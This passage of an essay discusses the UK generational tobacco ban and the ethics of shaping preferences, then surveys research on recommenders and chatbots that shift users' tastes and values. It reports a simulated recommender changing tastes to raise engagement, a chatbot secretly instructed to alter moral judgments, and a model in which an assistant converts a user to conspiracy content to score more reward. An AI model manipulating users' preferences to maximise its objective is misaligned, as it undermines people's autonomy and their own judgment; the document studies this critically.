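Most smokers start young, which is encouraging for a generational ban. About 83% start in their teens, according to the NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco* (2024, updated 2026). A large New Zealand study cited in Kniess's *Shaping people's preferences* (2024) found an initiation rate of 3.1% among people aged 20 to 24, 1.4% among those aged 25 to 34, and below 1% in older groups. Someone who reaches 25 without smoking will probably never start, so a ban that keeps people from smoking until then may have little desire left to block.

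However, the same figures show that many smokers began before shops could legally sell to them. One former smoker quoted in the government's announcement started at eleven. Teenagers get cigarettes from other people. According to Costello's paper, in New Zealand these people are a much more important source than shops, and family members are becoming more important relative to friends.

The ban might reduce this supply, but only gradually. When it begins in 2027, the youngest person who can legally buy tobacco in the UK will be 18, and a sixteen-year-old may well have a friend of that age. By 2037 the youngest legal buyer will be 28, and few sixteen-year-olds have friends that old. Many will still have a parent who can buy tobacco, and the ban won't cover most parents of teenagers for another couple of decades.

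Nobody has yet followed a generation under such a ban, so the closest evidence comes from places that raised the purchase age. England raised it from 16 to 18 in October 2007. Using household surveys, Jenny Fidler and Robert West (2010) found that the smoking rate among 16- and 17-year-olds fell from 23.7% to 16.6% after the change, a larger drop than among adults. The comparison with adults matters because England had banned smoking in enclosed public places three months earlier, which could have reduced smoking at every age.

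The town of Needham, Massachusetts, raised its tobacco purchase age to 21 in 2005, when its neighbours still allowed sales at 18. Shari Kessel Schneider and colleagues (2016) compared surveys of high-school students there with surveys in 16 nearby communities. Between 2006 and 2010, the share who had smoked in the past month fell from 13% to 7% in Needham and from 15% to 12% elsewhere. Most of these students were too young to buy cigarettes under either rule, so the change may have worked by stopping older friends from buying cigarettes for them. But Needham is a single town, and it may have differed from its neighbours in ways the surveys didn't measure.

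The UK government relied partly on England's experience when it projected the effects of its own ban. Its 2023 plan, *Stopping the start*, said that smoking among people aged 14 to 30 in England could be close to zero as early as 2040. This depends heavily on the model's assumption about how much the ban would reduce the rate at which young people start smoking. If that rate fell by 30% every year, about 3% of it (0.7¹⁰) would remain after ten years, but if it fell by 10% every year, about 35% would remain. We can't tell from a single rise in the purchase age whether its effect would repeat year after year.

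These figures also measure whether people smoke, not whether they want to. Surveys count both a seventeen-year-old who has never thought about cigarettes and one who is desperate for one but can't get it as non-smokers. To estimate *q*, researchers would have to ask young people whether they would smoke if they could buy cigarettes freely. The evidence supports the claim that raising the age of sale reduces smoking. Much of this reduction is probably prevention, since people rarely start later, but any estimate of the share would be a guess.

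### Why it isn't enough to help people get what they want

Liberals usually defend health laws by arguing that the laws help people reach goals they already have. Philosophers call this means paternalism. John Stuart Mill gave the example of stopping a man from stepping onto a broken bridge because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Ends paternalism pushes people towards goals they don't share. Means paternalism appeals to people who believe in state neutrality, the principle that governments shouldn't base laws on a view about which ways of life are best.

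Kniess considers three ways to defend strict tobacco laws as means paternalism and finds none of them fully convincing.

One way to justify overriding smokers' desire to smoke is to appeal to their latent preferences, such as a wish to quit that their behaviour doesn't reveal. But a smoker may want to quit and also want the government to stay out of it. Earlier taxes and stigma may also have caused some of the regret that smokers report, in which case the government would be citing a preference it had helped to create.

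Another approach is to ask what smokers would want if they were fully informed and rational. This may differ from what they want now, because most of them started young, nicotine is addictive, and people are bad at weighing distant risks. Yet people also choose careers and partners without full information or perfect rationality, and we wouldn't let an official correct those choices. The more a government has to idealise someone's preferences, the less plausible it is that those preferences are still the person's own.

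The last approach is to rely on what people will think afterwards. This raises the problem of predicted approval again, this time for a whole population instead of Jill. Most former smokers are glad they stopped, but many of them chose to, and people whom the state forced to stop might feel differently.

These defences fit a generational ban even less well than they fit a ban on all sales. A ten-year-old who has never thought about smoking has no latent wish to quit, and if the ban works she will never have one. Many adults want to be healthy but still accept risks to their health for things they enjoy, so it isn't enough for a defender to reply that she already wants to be healthy and that the ban serves this end. Whether she would have accepted such risks depends on preferences she hasn't formed yet, which the ban is meant to influence.

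### Preference architecture

An earlier article, *Libertarian Paternalism and the Problem of Preference Architecture* (Kniess 2021), raises a more general difficulty for means paternalism. Thaler and Sunstein defend nudges partly by saying influence is inevitable. A cafeteria has to put some food first, and whatever comes first will sell better, so the manager may as well put the salad there. They call the arrangement of options choice architecture.

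Kniess asks what would happen if a law made the salad-first layout permanent and some people never ate in any other kind of cafeteria. In time, the layout would probably affect what they liked as well as what they picked. Governments can't avoid having this kind of influence, which Kniess calls preference architecture. This is a problem for Thaler and Sunstein, who defend nudging partly on the grounds that influencing choices is inevitable. If inevitability makes that influence acceptable, it seems to make influencing people's ends acceptable too, which they want to avoid. If it doesn't, they lose one of their best arguments for nudging. Sunstein answers that any paternalism about ends is likely to be modest. That may be true of a fuel-economy label, but it's hard to say the same of a law whose stated purpose is to create a generation that doesn't smoke.

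Long before he wrote about nudges, Sunstein argued in *Legal Interference with Private Preferences* (1986) that the case for deferring to people's preferences is weaker when those preferences are themselves a product of the law or of limited options. The demand for cigarettes seems to be an example, since it grew under laws that let companies sell and advertise them almost anywhere. He also thought that citizens might sometimes use law to bind themselves in line with their preferences about their own preferences, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast. A generational ban doesn't fit that second idea well, because the people who voted for it can still buy cigarettes, and nobody it covers was old enough to vote in the last general election before it passed.

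### Kniess's case for shaping what people will want

Kniess's own defence of tobacco control starts from the same point about inevitability. If a government does nothing, children will still form their preferences under somebody's influence. For most of the last century, the tobacco industry was particularly good at influencing them, associating smoking with daring for boys and with empowerment for girls. Leaving preferences to the market is therefore a choice about how they will form, and a government has to justify that choice like any other.

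Kniess thinks that to choose neutrally, a government should protect generic goods, which people need for almost any plan of life, such as health, liberty, wealth and opportunity. A monk and a mountaineer disagree about how to live, but both need working lungs. A government can therefore discourage smoking without declaring that smokers live badly. But it must weigh health against the other generic goods and use means that are as open and unintrusive as possible.

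Kniess applies this to the groups that tobacco laws affect. Adult non-smokers lose little, because few of them would start smoking. Future people lose an option they aren't attached to, and gain protection from a habit that many would have taken up as teenagers and come to regret. Some of them might still have valued smoking, but Kniess expects such people to be about as rare, once smoking's social meaning has faded, as people who now miss duelling. Current smokers have the most serious complaints, though a ban by date of birth meets many of these by letting them keep smoking. Kniess concludes that shaping preferences can be permissible and sometimes even a duty, mainly because of the benefit to future people. He compares it to governments' past efforts to discourage footbinding, which protected girls who would otherwise have grown up expecting it.

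This seems a better defence than any appeal to existing preferences, but two parts are weaker than the rest. Kniess expects few complaints from future people partly because the policy will have changed what they want. A state that suppressed a minority religion could also expect few people to miss it after three generations. Kniess can answer that religion is usually central to a person's life, while smoking rarely is, and that suppressing a religion protects no generic good. That answer is persuasive, but it means the lack of complaints adds nothing to the argument.

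The other doubt is about Kniess's claim that the interests of future people would outweigh those of current smokers if we count enough generations. A ban on all sales might protect future people even better, since it would stop parents and older friends from legally buying the cigarettes that teenagers smoke. Comparing total interests could therefore easily favour the harsher law. To explain why current smokers should be exempt, we need to look at what each person would lose.

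*In Our Best Interest* (2018), by the philosopher Jason Hanna, argues that we may interfere with people whenever it serves their best interests and wrongs nobody else. On that view, shaping people's ends is not especially suspect, but the exemption for existing smokers needs explaining, because they are in the most immediate danger. One possible explanation is that a sudden ban would do many of them more harm than good, by driving them to smuggled cigarettes or causing severe withdrawal.

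Hanna has also written about the charge that policies that shape preferences are manipulative. A generational ban seems fairly safe from that charge while it is new, because the government announced its aim and every tobacco shop will have to display the birth date at the till. In this respect the ban is more like a filter on food adverts that Alice's assistant told her about than the secret one. But a child born this year won't have followed the debate. By the time she can judge the policy for herself, it may already have affected what she wants, so the public notice helps her less than being told about the filter helped Alice.

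### Two forty-year-olds

In the summer of 2049, a forty-year-old man born on 31 December 2008 will be able to buy cigarettes in the UK, but his colleague born the next day will not. An ordinary age limit only makes people wait until they are old enough, whereas this ban will apply to the colleague for life.

Addiction is probably the best reason for treating the two groups differently. If sales stopped, someone who has smoked for thirty years would suffer, and someone who never started would not. Smokers may also have built friendships and daily routines around the habit. They started when the law allowed it and the state taxed every pack, so they could reasonably expect to be able to continue.

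These reasons all support an exception for smokers, but the law exempts everyone born before 2009. If the older man has never smoked, he has no addiction, habit or reliance to protect, yet he keeps a freedom that his colleague lacks. A register of existing smokers would match the reasons better, but it would require people to identify themselves to the state as addicts, and shops would have to check more than a date of birth. The birth date looks like a tolerable substitute, mainly because few older non-smokers will use the extra freedom it gives them.

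The mismatch is more serious for some people born after the cutoff. A seventeen-year-old who has been smoking since she was fourteen already wants cigarettes, and may be as dependent on them as an adult. Shops already couldn't legally sell to her, but the ban removes her prospect of buying from them at 18. For her, it overrides an existing desire. England's children's commissioner has asked for support for children who already use nicotine, and there's a good case for treating them as existing smokers despite their birth dates. The UK at least allows her to buy vapes when she is 18, but the Maldives bans vapes for everyone, so a young smoker there has no such substitute.

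The ban also overrides the desires of people who later come to want tobacco. Suppose a woman born in 2010 decides at thirty, knowing the risks, that she would like a cigar at her wedding. She isn't addicted, and one cigar will do her little harm. She already has the desire, so the government can't justify the ban to her as merely preventing one. It can say that it has no practical way to let shops sell to her but not to people of her age who would become addicted. That may be a good enough reason, given that smoking kills about 75,000 people a year in the UK and that she is giving up very little. But she would be going without for the sake of other people, so the reason isn't paternalistic. It is also weaker in the Maldives, where she would break the law even by smoking a cigar that somebody gave her.

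## Recommender systems and chatbots that change what people want

Lawmakers who pass a generational tobacco ban set out to change what people will want, and they have to defend that aim in public. Recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, videos or products each user sees, can change what people want without anyone intending it. This can happen whenever changing users' tastes would raise the number that developers trained the system to maximise. Chatbots choose which considerations to raise when somebody asks for advice, and this may have a similar effect.

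### What engagement figures register

Platforms rank most content by predicted engagement (clicks, likes, comments and viewing time). In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) give two reasons why some tastes bring a platform more engagement than others. The platform may have more content for one taste than for another, and people with a strong taste for one kind of thing may engage more than people with mild tastes. A recommender can therefore increase engagement by finding out what people like or by changing what they like.

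Whether a recommender system gets more views by changing a user's taste depends on the period over which it maximizes them. Suppose a video site shows Maya ten videos a week. She likes gardening and watches five of every ten gardening videos. If she came to like celebrity feuds, she would watch eight of every ten feud videos, but changing her taste would take three weeks of feud videos, and she would watch only two a week during that time. A system that maximizes views over one week would show her gardening videos, which get five views instead of two. Over ten weeks, gardening gets 50 views and feuds get 3 × 2 + 7 × 8 = 62. Changing Maya's taste gets more views over any period longer than six weeks.

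The system can arrive at this strategy without any concept of a taste, using only data in which some sequences of recommendations led to more viewing later. Recommenders have traditionally served people's immediate tastes, but according to Carroll and colleagues, companies increasingly optimise engagement over longer periods. They usually do this with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward in the long run.

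Engagement figures reflect overriding, at least roughly. If the site hides gardening videos while Maya is still looking for them, she watches less and may go elsewhere. But suppose she would have loved the cello if she had come across a few good recordings. The site never showed her any, so her viewing history contains no clicks or skips that would distinguish her from someone the cello would have bored. Her total viewing may even be higher as a result, because she spends her evenings watching feuds. Training a system on engagement therefore penalizes overriding people's desires but not preventing them.

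### A simulation with a random recommender as the baseline

Carroll and colleagues simulated a recommender and its users to see how a recommender might shift people's tastes. In their model, a user's taste at a given moment is a vector (a list of numbers), and so is each item. An item's value to the user is the product of the two vectors, found by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. We can picture the vectors as arrows pointing around a circle. If the arrows have length 1, an item's value is 1 when it points the same way as the user's taste, 0 when it is at right angles, and −1 when it points the opposite way. The simulated users start with tastes near 130 degrees, so they would value an item at 80 degrees at about 0.64 and one at 270 degrees at about −0.77.

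At each step the recommender offers a selection of items, the user chooses one with some randomness, and the user's taste then shifts. This shift follows an economic theory in which people adopt tastes that suit what they expect to be offered, so these users behave rather like Elster's fox. Carroll and colleagues also made users choose less randomly when their tastes lay around 80 or 270 degrees. Predictable users are easier to serve, so a recommender gains by moving users' tastes towards those regions.

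Real companies can't observe tastes directly, only what they showed people and what people chose. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on 7,500 such histories from the simulation to infer users' tastes from their choices. They then used it to forecast how tastes would change under a recommender that had not yet been deployed.

They also needed a standard for deciding which changes to worry about. Ideally they would have asked how a person's tastes would develop if they could see all content and choose freely among it. Nobody can collect data on that, so they used a recommender that shows items at random, and called the changes under it natural preference shifts. They then valued each item a user chose three ways: by the user's taste at the time, by their initial taste, and by the taste they would have had at that point under random recommendations.

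| Recommender | Value by current taste | Value by initial taste | Value by natural taste | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

(The sums differ slightly from the totals of the rounded figures.) The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one, but its sum was 35% worse. Users ended up choosing things that had no value by their initial tastes and negative value by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. The short-horizon recommender pushed tastes in the same direction, though less far. Its sum was 40% worse than that of a long-horizon recommender that Carroll and colleagues penalised for moving people away from their initial and natural tastes.

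The 40% figure is unsurprising, because the penalised recommender's training objective gave equal weight to the same three values that make up the sum. The comparison between the two unpenalised recommenders is more informative, since neither was trained to maximise the sum. The forecasts also somewhat overestimated the score of the worst recommender, the unpenalised long-horizon one. Its sum was 8.91 when Carroll and colleagues evaluated it with their forecasting model, but 6.33 when they used the users' true tastes. The forecast still ranked it below the penalised recommender, but a company that relied on the forecast would have underestimated the problem.

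These numbers don't measure what a real platform does to its users. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to shift tastes, and that not every real setting is like this. They also assumed they knew the rule connecting tastes to choices, and their simulation leaves out many beliefs about the world that real people's tastes depend on. The simulation does show that the incentive can work as Maya's case suggests, and that a company could in principle look for its effects before releasing a new system.

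The random baseline can also flag harmless changes. Suppose Lena wants to stay open to new interests, and a recommender introduces her to choral music, which she comes to love over several weeks. A random recommender would have shown her one choir among thousands of unrelated items, so her "natural" taste would not include choirs and the metric would count her new love as a deviation. Carroll and colleagues accept such false positives. They list a few kinds of change that they trust and treat any other change as a reason to investigate further, and they don't want a system that simply keeps people's tastes fixed.

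A random recommender also prevents desires. Many tastes need repeated exposure, just as the village women in Bangladesh needed time before they wanted to learn to read. A random stream rarely shows anyone the same sort of thing often enough for these tastes to form. If we treat the desires people end up with as natural, we overlook the ones that randomness prevented.

Unlike engagement figures, the comparison can reveal a prevented desire, at least in a simulation, where researchers can run the same user twice. If random recommendations would have given Maya a taste for the cello and the actual recommender did not, the videos she watches will be worth less when judged by her natural taste, and the score will fall.

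### Experiments on real feeds

Researchers can't observe how the same person would respond to two different feeds over the same period, but they can randomly assign similar people to different feeds. In the first large experiments of this kind, academics working with Meta altered what people saw on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, for instance by replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one or showing fewer posts from like-minded sources. These changes had no detectable effect on polarization or other political attitudes.

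One reason may be that the researchers were switching algorithms off for people who had already used them for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching the algorithm on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Among them, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative in their opinions on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off for the other three-quarters had no comparable effect, even though the larger size of that group should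 have made an effect easier to detect.

Two other teams used browser extensions to re-order posts in people's feeds as they scrolled. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a language model to identify posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved these up or down the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days. Northeastern University reports that people who saw fewer such posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about 2 points cooler. The team removed no posts, and one member says the re-ranking was essentially unnoticeable to participants.

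*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. For six months around the 2024 election, participants had either their normal feed or one of five alternatives, which promoted material such as compassionate comments, posts likely to appeal to both parties, or news from reliable sources. On average, the alternatives reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points out of 100. They had no significant effect on seven of the ten main outcomes, including mental health, empathy for the other side and support for partisan violence. News knowledge didn't improve either, even among people who received extra news.

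Only some of the things these experiments measured are close to desires. Time spent on a platform is behaviour, and a doubtful sign of what people want. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the alternative feeds cut time spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but raised it on X by 0.32 minutes. Pooled over the three platforms, participants reported slightly worse experiences. Warmth towards a party is an attitude, and someone may feel it without it changing what they want.

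The policy question that Gauthier and colleagues asked comes closer to measuring what people want, because a person who ranks policy areas by priority is stating a preference in the strict sense. People who switched to the algorithm gave higher priority to inflation, immigration and crime. But neither they nor those who switched away from it showed a detectable change in party identification, affective polarization or well-being. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the authors works, suggests that opinions about current issues change faster than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to shift.

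There is less evidence on whether any of these changes last. Stray and colleagues ran their final survey while the alternative feeds were still operating. They argue that six months is long enough for people to settle into a new feed, so the effects would continue for as long as the feeds did, but this doesn't show what would happen if the normal feeds came back. The best evidence of a lasting effect is the asymmetry on X, for which Gauthier and colleagues have a plausible explanation. People who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative political activists. A chronological feed still shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so switching the algorithm off doesn't undo its influence. This would explain why the Meta experiments found nothing, but it is an inference from two groups of users, since nobody in the study had the algorithm switched on and then off again.

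All of these effects are small, and they concern politics, where people tend to have firm views. They offer little guidance on whether a feed could give somebody a taste for celebrity feuds, but they are evidence against the idea that feeds can transform people's deepest commitments within a few months.

### Moral judgments and values after a conversation

A feed influences people through many posts, most of them seen for a few seconds. A chatbot can respond to a particular person's reasons, so a single conversation might have more influence. Two experiments from 2026 tested this, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

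Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. The chatbot argued for leniency if a participant had rated an act above five and for strictness if the rating was below five. Participants also discussed four other acts with a neutral chatbot that avoided moral questions.

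When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and two weeks later it was 4.67. When it argued for leniency, the rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. The effects ranged from 0.74 to 1.58 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*) immediately afterwards and from 1.04 to just over 2 when measured again 14 to 16 days later. Ratings of the acts discussed in the neutral conversations hardly changed. Participants' views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers also mostly stayed the same, although those the chatbot had pushed towards strictness wanted more punishment two weeks later.

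These numbers are uncertain. Only 47 people came back for the follow-up, and 26 of them had given any rating low enough for the chatbot to argue for strictness. The chatbot also always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway when people answer a question twice. The neutral conversations are a weak check on this because they covered both high and low ratings, whose drifts would cancel out. Teng and colleagues say their further analyses rule out this drift as the explanation. A simpler comparison of the two chatbots, which measures how far people moved in proportion to their starting point, gives a more modest effect after two weeks (*d* = 0.41, *p* = 0.043), and only with two outliers removed.

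Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude that people were unaware of the influence. That may be right, but someone can notice a chatbot arguing with them and still rate it no more convincing than another.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, studied chatbots that were not set up to persuade anyone. Each of 200 American adults wrote advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in a city where one's partner doesn't want to live. After each dilemma, participants rated from 1 to 6 how much they resembled people with various values. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The chatbot's instructions named no values and forbade it to recommend anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated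 the considerations in the dilemma.

People who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight than the readers did to personal values, such as achievement, relative to social ones, such as concern for others. The difference was 0.43 scale points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini, with effect sizes from 0.37 to 0.51. After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the differences ranged from −0.06 to 0.08, and none was significant. About a third of this narrowing came from the readers, who had also drifted towards personal values, and the rest came from chatbot users moving back.

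The study's design leaves unclear how much the conversation itself contributed, since talking to a chatbot took almost four minutes longer than reading the text. Still, models from three companies moved people in nearly the same direction without instructions to do so. How much participants liked or trusted the chatbot did not predict how far their values moved, so asking users whether an assistant has influenced them may not be a good way to find out.

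### Why one change lasted and the other faded

| | Teng and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's task | Change the person's rating in a set direction | Help the person think, without recommending anything |
| What people rated | How wrong particular acts were | How important general values were to them |
| Final measurement | Two weeks later, on the same acts | Minutes later, after a new dilemma |
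| Result | The change was still there | The difference from the control group had gone |

The two experiments differ in so many ways that both results could be right. Arguments may influence people for longer than emphasis does. A chatbot that argues that nepotism isn't so bad gives its user reasons, which the user may remember when a researcher asks about the same manager two weeks later. The user may also remember the second rating and repeat it. A chatbot that dwells on career prospects makes ambition prominent for a while, until the next problem brings up something else.

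Rahman and colleagues draw a related distinction between a person's underlying order of values, which usually changes over years, and the priorities active during a particular judgment. This resembles the distinction between standing and occurrent desires. Most people have some standing desire for success, and a conversation about a job offer could activate it without making it stronger. If so, the participants' desires hardly changed, although someone deciding about a real job in those few minutes might still have chosen differently.

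The X experiment suggests another way for a change to last. People who follow new accounts change which posts they see later, and those posts continue to influence them. A chatbot consulted every day might have a lasting effect in the same way, even if the effect of each conversation fades within an hour. Neither chatbot experiment tested this, because each participant discussed a given matter only once.

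Researchers could separate these explanations with one larger experiment. Some chatbots would argue for a position and others would only help people think. Two weeks later, the researchers would ask participants about the original case, a new case of the same kind and their general values. If people had changed only their view of the original case, this would suggest that they had remembered an argument. If they had also changed their view of the new case, something closer to their values would have changed. The small effects on punishment in Hong Kong are only weak evidence for the first result, because the chatbot's instructions were about immorality, not punishment.

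### Value judgments in real conversations

Outside the laboratory, few users talk to a chatbot instructed to change their morals. People more often ask a chatbot what they should think. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such requests in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The conversations were with Claude, an assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. Another Claude model classified the conversations so that no researcher had to read users' messages.

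Researchers looked for "value judgment distortion potential", which arises when users hand over moral judgments to the AI, so that its values could displace their own. In a mild case, the user sometimes asks for the AI's opinion about values but keeps the final say. In a moderate case, the user regularly treats the AI as the judge of right and wrong, and in a severe case, the user systematically hands over moral judgment. In a typical pattern, users repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude gave confident verdicts, called people "toxic" or "narcissistic", and rarely asked users about their own values.

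According to Anthropic, about 1 in 2,100 conversations carried a severe risk of harm, about 1 in 210 a moderate risk and about 1 in 70 a mild one. At a hundred million conversations a day, a volume Sharma and colleagues use as an illustration, about 48,000 a day would carry a severe risk. The researchers found no case in which a user's values had become distorted, though they did find users who had adopted false beliefs or sent messages they regretted. They caution that their method would catch a distortion only if the user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation.

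People seem to like these exchanges. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. Because developers use people's ratings in training, this could give chatbots an incentive like the one recommenders have. The evidence that this happens is weaker. Sharma and colleagues found that one of the models Anthropic uses to represent human preferences in training neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged such replies.

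Users in these conversations usually asked for the verdicts themselves, so it would be odd to say that Claude overrode anything. But the study's definition of harm may be too narrow to cover prevention. Sharma and colleagues count a value judgment as distorted if it is inauthentic to the person's values, which assumes that the person has relevant values. A sixteen-year-old who asks a chatbot what matters in a relationship may not have any yet. If she adopts its answer, she hasn't gone against a value she held, but she may never form the one she would have reached by herself. Sharma and colleagues say that values are something each person must discover, so they have reason to care about her case even though their measure would not count it.

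### A test of how models treat unusual values

Researchers can also test chatbots directly, without waiting for users to change. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests 25 language models on 3,000 questions from simulated users to measure how far the replies support people's control over their own lives. In the 500 questions on value manipulation, the user has an odd value, such as a strong attachment to palindromes, and must choose between it and an ordinary benefit such as money. A model scores well if it accepts the value and helps the user act on it, and badly if it steers the user towards the ordinary benefit.

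The average score was 42.1%. Meta's models averaged 56.2% and xAI's 52.0%. Anthropic's averaged 25.1%, the lowest of any developer, although they did best across the benchmark's six kinds of behaviour. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that scores on this part were relatively high because a model can do well by following instructions. If so, a model that seldom questions what its users say could appear to respect their values.

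A low score isn't always a fault, either. If you were about to turn down a well-paid job because of a palindrome, a friend would probably say something. If she gave you true information and left the decision to you, she would be doing what Betty did when she told Andy that tea was bad for him. Sturgeon and colleagues chose strange values because ordinary moral and political ones would have triggered the models' safety rules, so it is uncertain whether a model that argues against palindromes would also argue against someone's wish to become a nun. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the benchmark grades what they write, not its effect on readers. It also covers only values that the user has already stated.

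### Whether anyone has measured a prevented desire

None of these studies was designed to measure desires that people never formed. The feed experiments recorded opinions, feelings and behaviour. In the chatbot experiments, participants answered questions about acts and values they had already rated. The study of real conversations examined them for departures from values that people already had.

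A randomised experiment could show whether a feed prevented a desire from forming, though only for groups. Researchers would recruit people with no interest in chess, for example, give half of them a feed that includes some chess and half a feed with none, and later ask who wants to play. If 80 out of 1,000 people in the first group want to and only 30 out of 1,000 in the second, the feed without chess has prevented the desire in about 50 people per thousand, but the researchers couldn't tell which people. The true number could be higher, because some people might want to play only if their feed has no chess, perhaps because that feed bores them. If there were 10 such people per thousand, the feed without chess prevented 60 desires and created 10.

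Gauthier and colleagues unintentionally came closest to this design. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 8.0% of those who stayed on it followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed. We could say that the algorithm gave 3.7% of people an interest they would not otherwise have had, or equally that the chronological feed prevented that interest. Which description is better depends on what people would otherwise have seen. These participants had been using the chronological feed, which favours the first description. The second fits a new user of X better, because the algorithmic feed was the platform's default.

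## Which of a person's changing preferences an AI assistant should serve

If feeds and chatbots can change what people want, developers who build assistants to serve their users' preferences also have to decide which preferences count. An assistant could serve the preferences its user has now, the ones they will end up with, or the ones they would have had without its influence. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for making this choice in the 2024 paper that opens with Alice and her fast food. All eight have serious faults, and they differ in when they lead an assistant to prevent desires and when to override them.

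### A model in which preferences can change

AI researchers often describe a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state *s*, the AI system takes an action *a*, the world moves to a new state *s′* with some probability, and a reward function *R* scores the step. The system looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total score. The number of steps included in that total is the horizon. When the system works for a person, *R* represents what that person wants, and *R* never changes.

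In the dynamic-reward version that Carroll and colleagues propose, it can. They add a parameter *θ* for the person's state of mind, and each value of *θ* has its own reward function, *Rθ*(*s*, *a*, *s′*). A transition function, *T*(*s′*, *θ′* | *s*, *θ*, *a*), gives the probability of each next state and each next value of *θ*, so an action can change the person as well as the world. Any of the reward functions can score any step, including steps at which the person has a different state of mind. We can therefore ask what someone thinks now about how an assistant would treat them after they had changed. (Strictly, *θ* also covers beliefs and moods, because methods that learn what people want from their choices and ratings can't easily separate these from preferences.)

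A situation is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. A policy influences the person if it changes how *θ* is likely to develop, compared with a policy of always doing nothing. An objective, meaning a rule for adding up scores, creates an influence incentive if every policy that scores highest under it influences the person.

By these definitions, preventing a desire is always a form of influence, because the desire would have formed if the assistant had not acted. Overriding a desire is not always influence, because an assistant that refuses a request may leave the person wanting exactly what they wanted before. In that case, the refusal shows up only as a low score under the person's current reward function.

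### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In the paper's main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. If it shows him the content, he is a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If it does nothing, he keeps his original views or returns to them. In each state of mind, Bob scores the actions as follows.

| | Show conspiracy content | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | +10 |
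| Converted Bob | +100 | −100 |

Each Bob also uses his own scores to judge the other's life. Original Bob wouldn't want to see this material even if he became a conspiracy theorist, and converted Bob would want to see it even if he lost interest. The situation is normatively ambiguous because the best policy for one is the worst for the other.

The real-time objective scores each step by the preferences the person has at that step, while the initial objective scores every step by the preferences they started with.

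| Horizon | Real-time, always show | Real-time, do nothing | Initial, always show | Initial, do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 | −200 | 20 |
| 3 steps | −100 + 200 = 100 | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| 10 steps | −100 + 900 = 800 | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |

An assistant maximising the real-time objective leaves Bob alone over a horizon of two steps, but converts him if the horizon is three steps or longer. It shows him the material once against his wishes, which removes his desire not to see it, and then earns 100 points a step under his new preferences. An assistant maximising the initial objective leaves him alone over any horizon.

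A defender of the real-time objective who argues that Bob is better off converted if the numbers are right must assume that a point from original Bob is worth as much as a point from converted Bob. If original Bob feels strongly enough, perhaps he should have scored the first video at −900, which would bring the ten-step total down to 0 and make inaction better. Converted Bob could then raise his own scores to +200, bringing the total back up to 900. This back-and-forth has no natural stopping point, and Carroll and colleagues compare it to strategic voting.

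The real-time objective is harder to defend in another of their examples. An assistant can put a person into a state of mind in which they score everything higher. In their ordinary state, they give inaction 5 and the influencing action 0. In the altered state, they give inaction 25 and the influencing action 20. They prefer inaction in both states. Over ten steps, inaction earns 50 points under the real-time objective, while influencing the person for nine steps and stopping at the tenth earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The objective therefore favors a course of action that the person would reject in either state.

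### When the starting point is the problem

How safe the initial objective looks depends on Bob's starting preferences. Suppose he is already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant learns his preferences. Showing him the content for ten steps then scores 1,000, and doing nothing scores −1,000. A single step without the content would be enough for him to want to be left alone, so the assistant prevents that desire from forming by showing him the content at every step.

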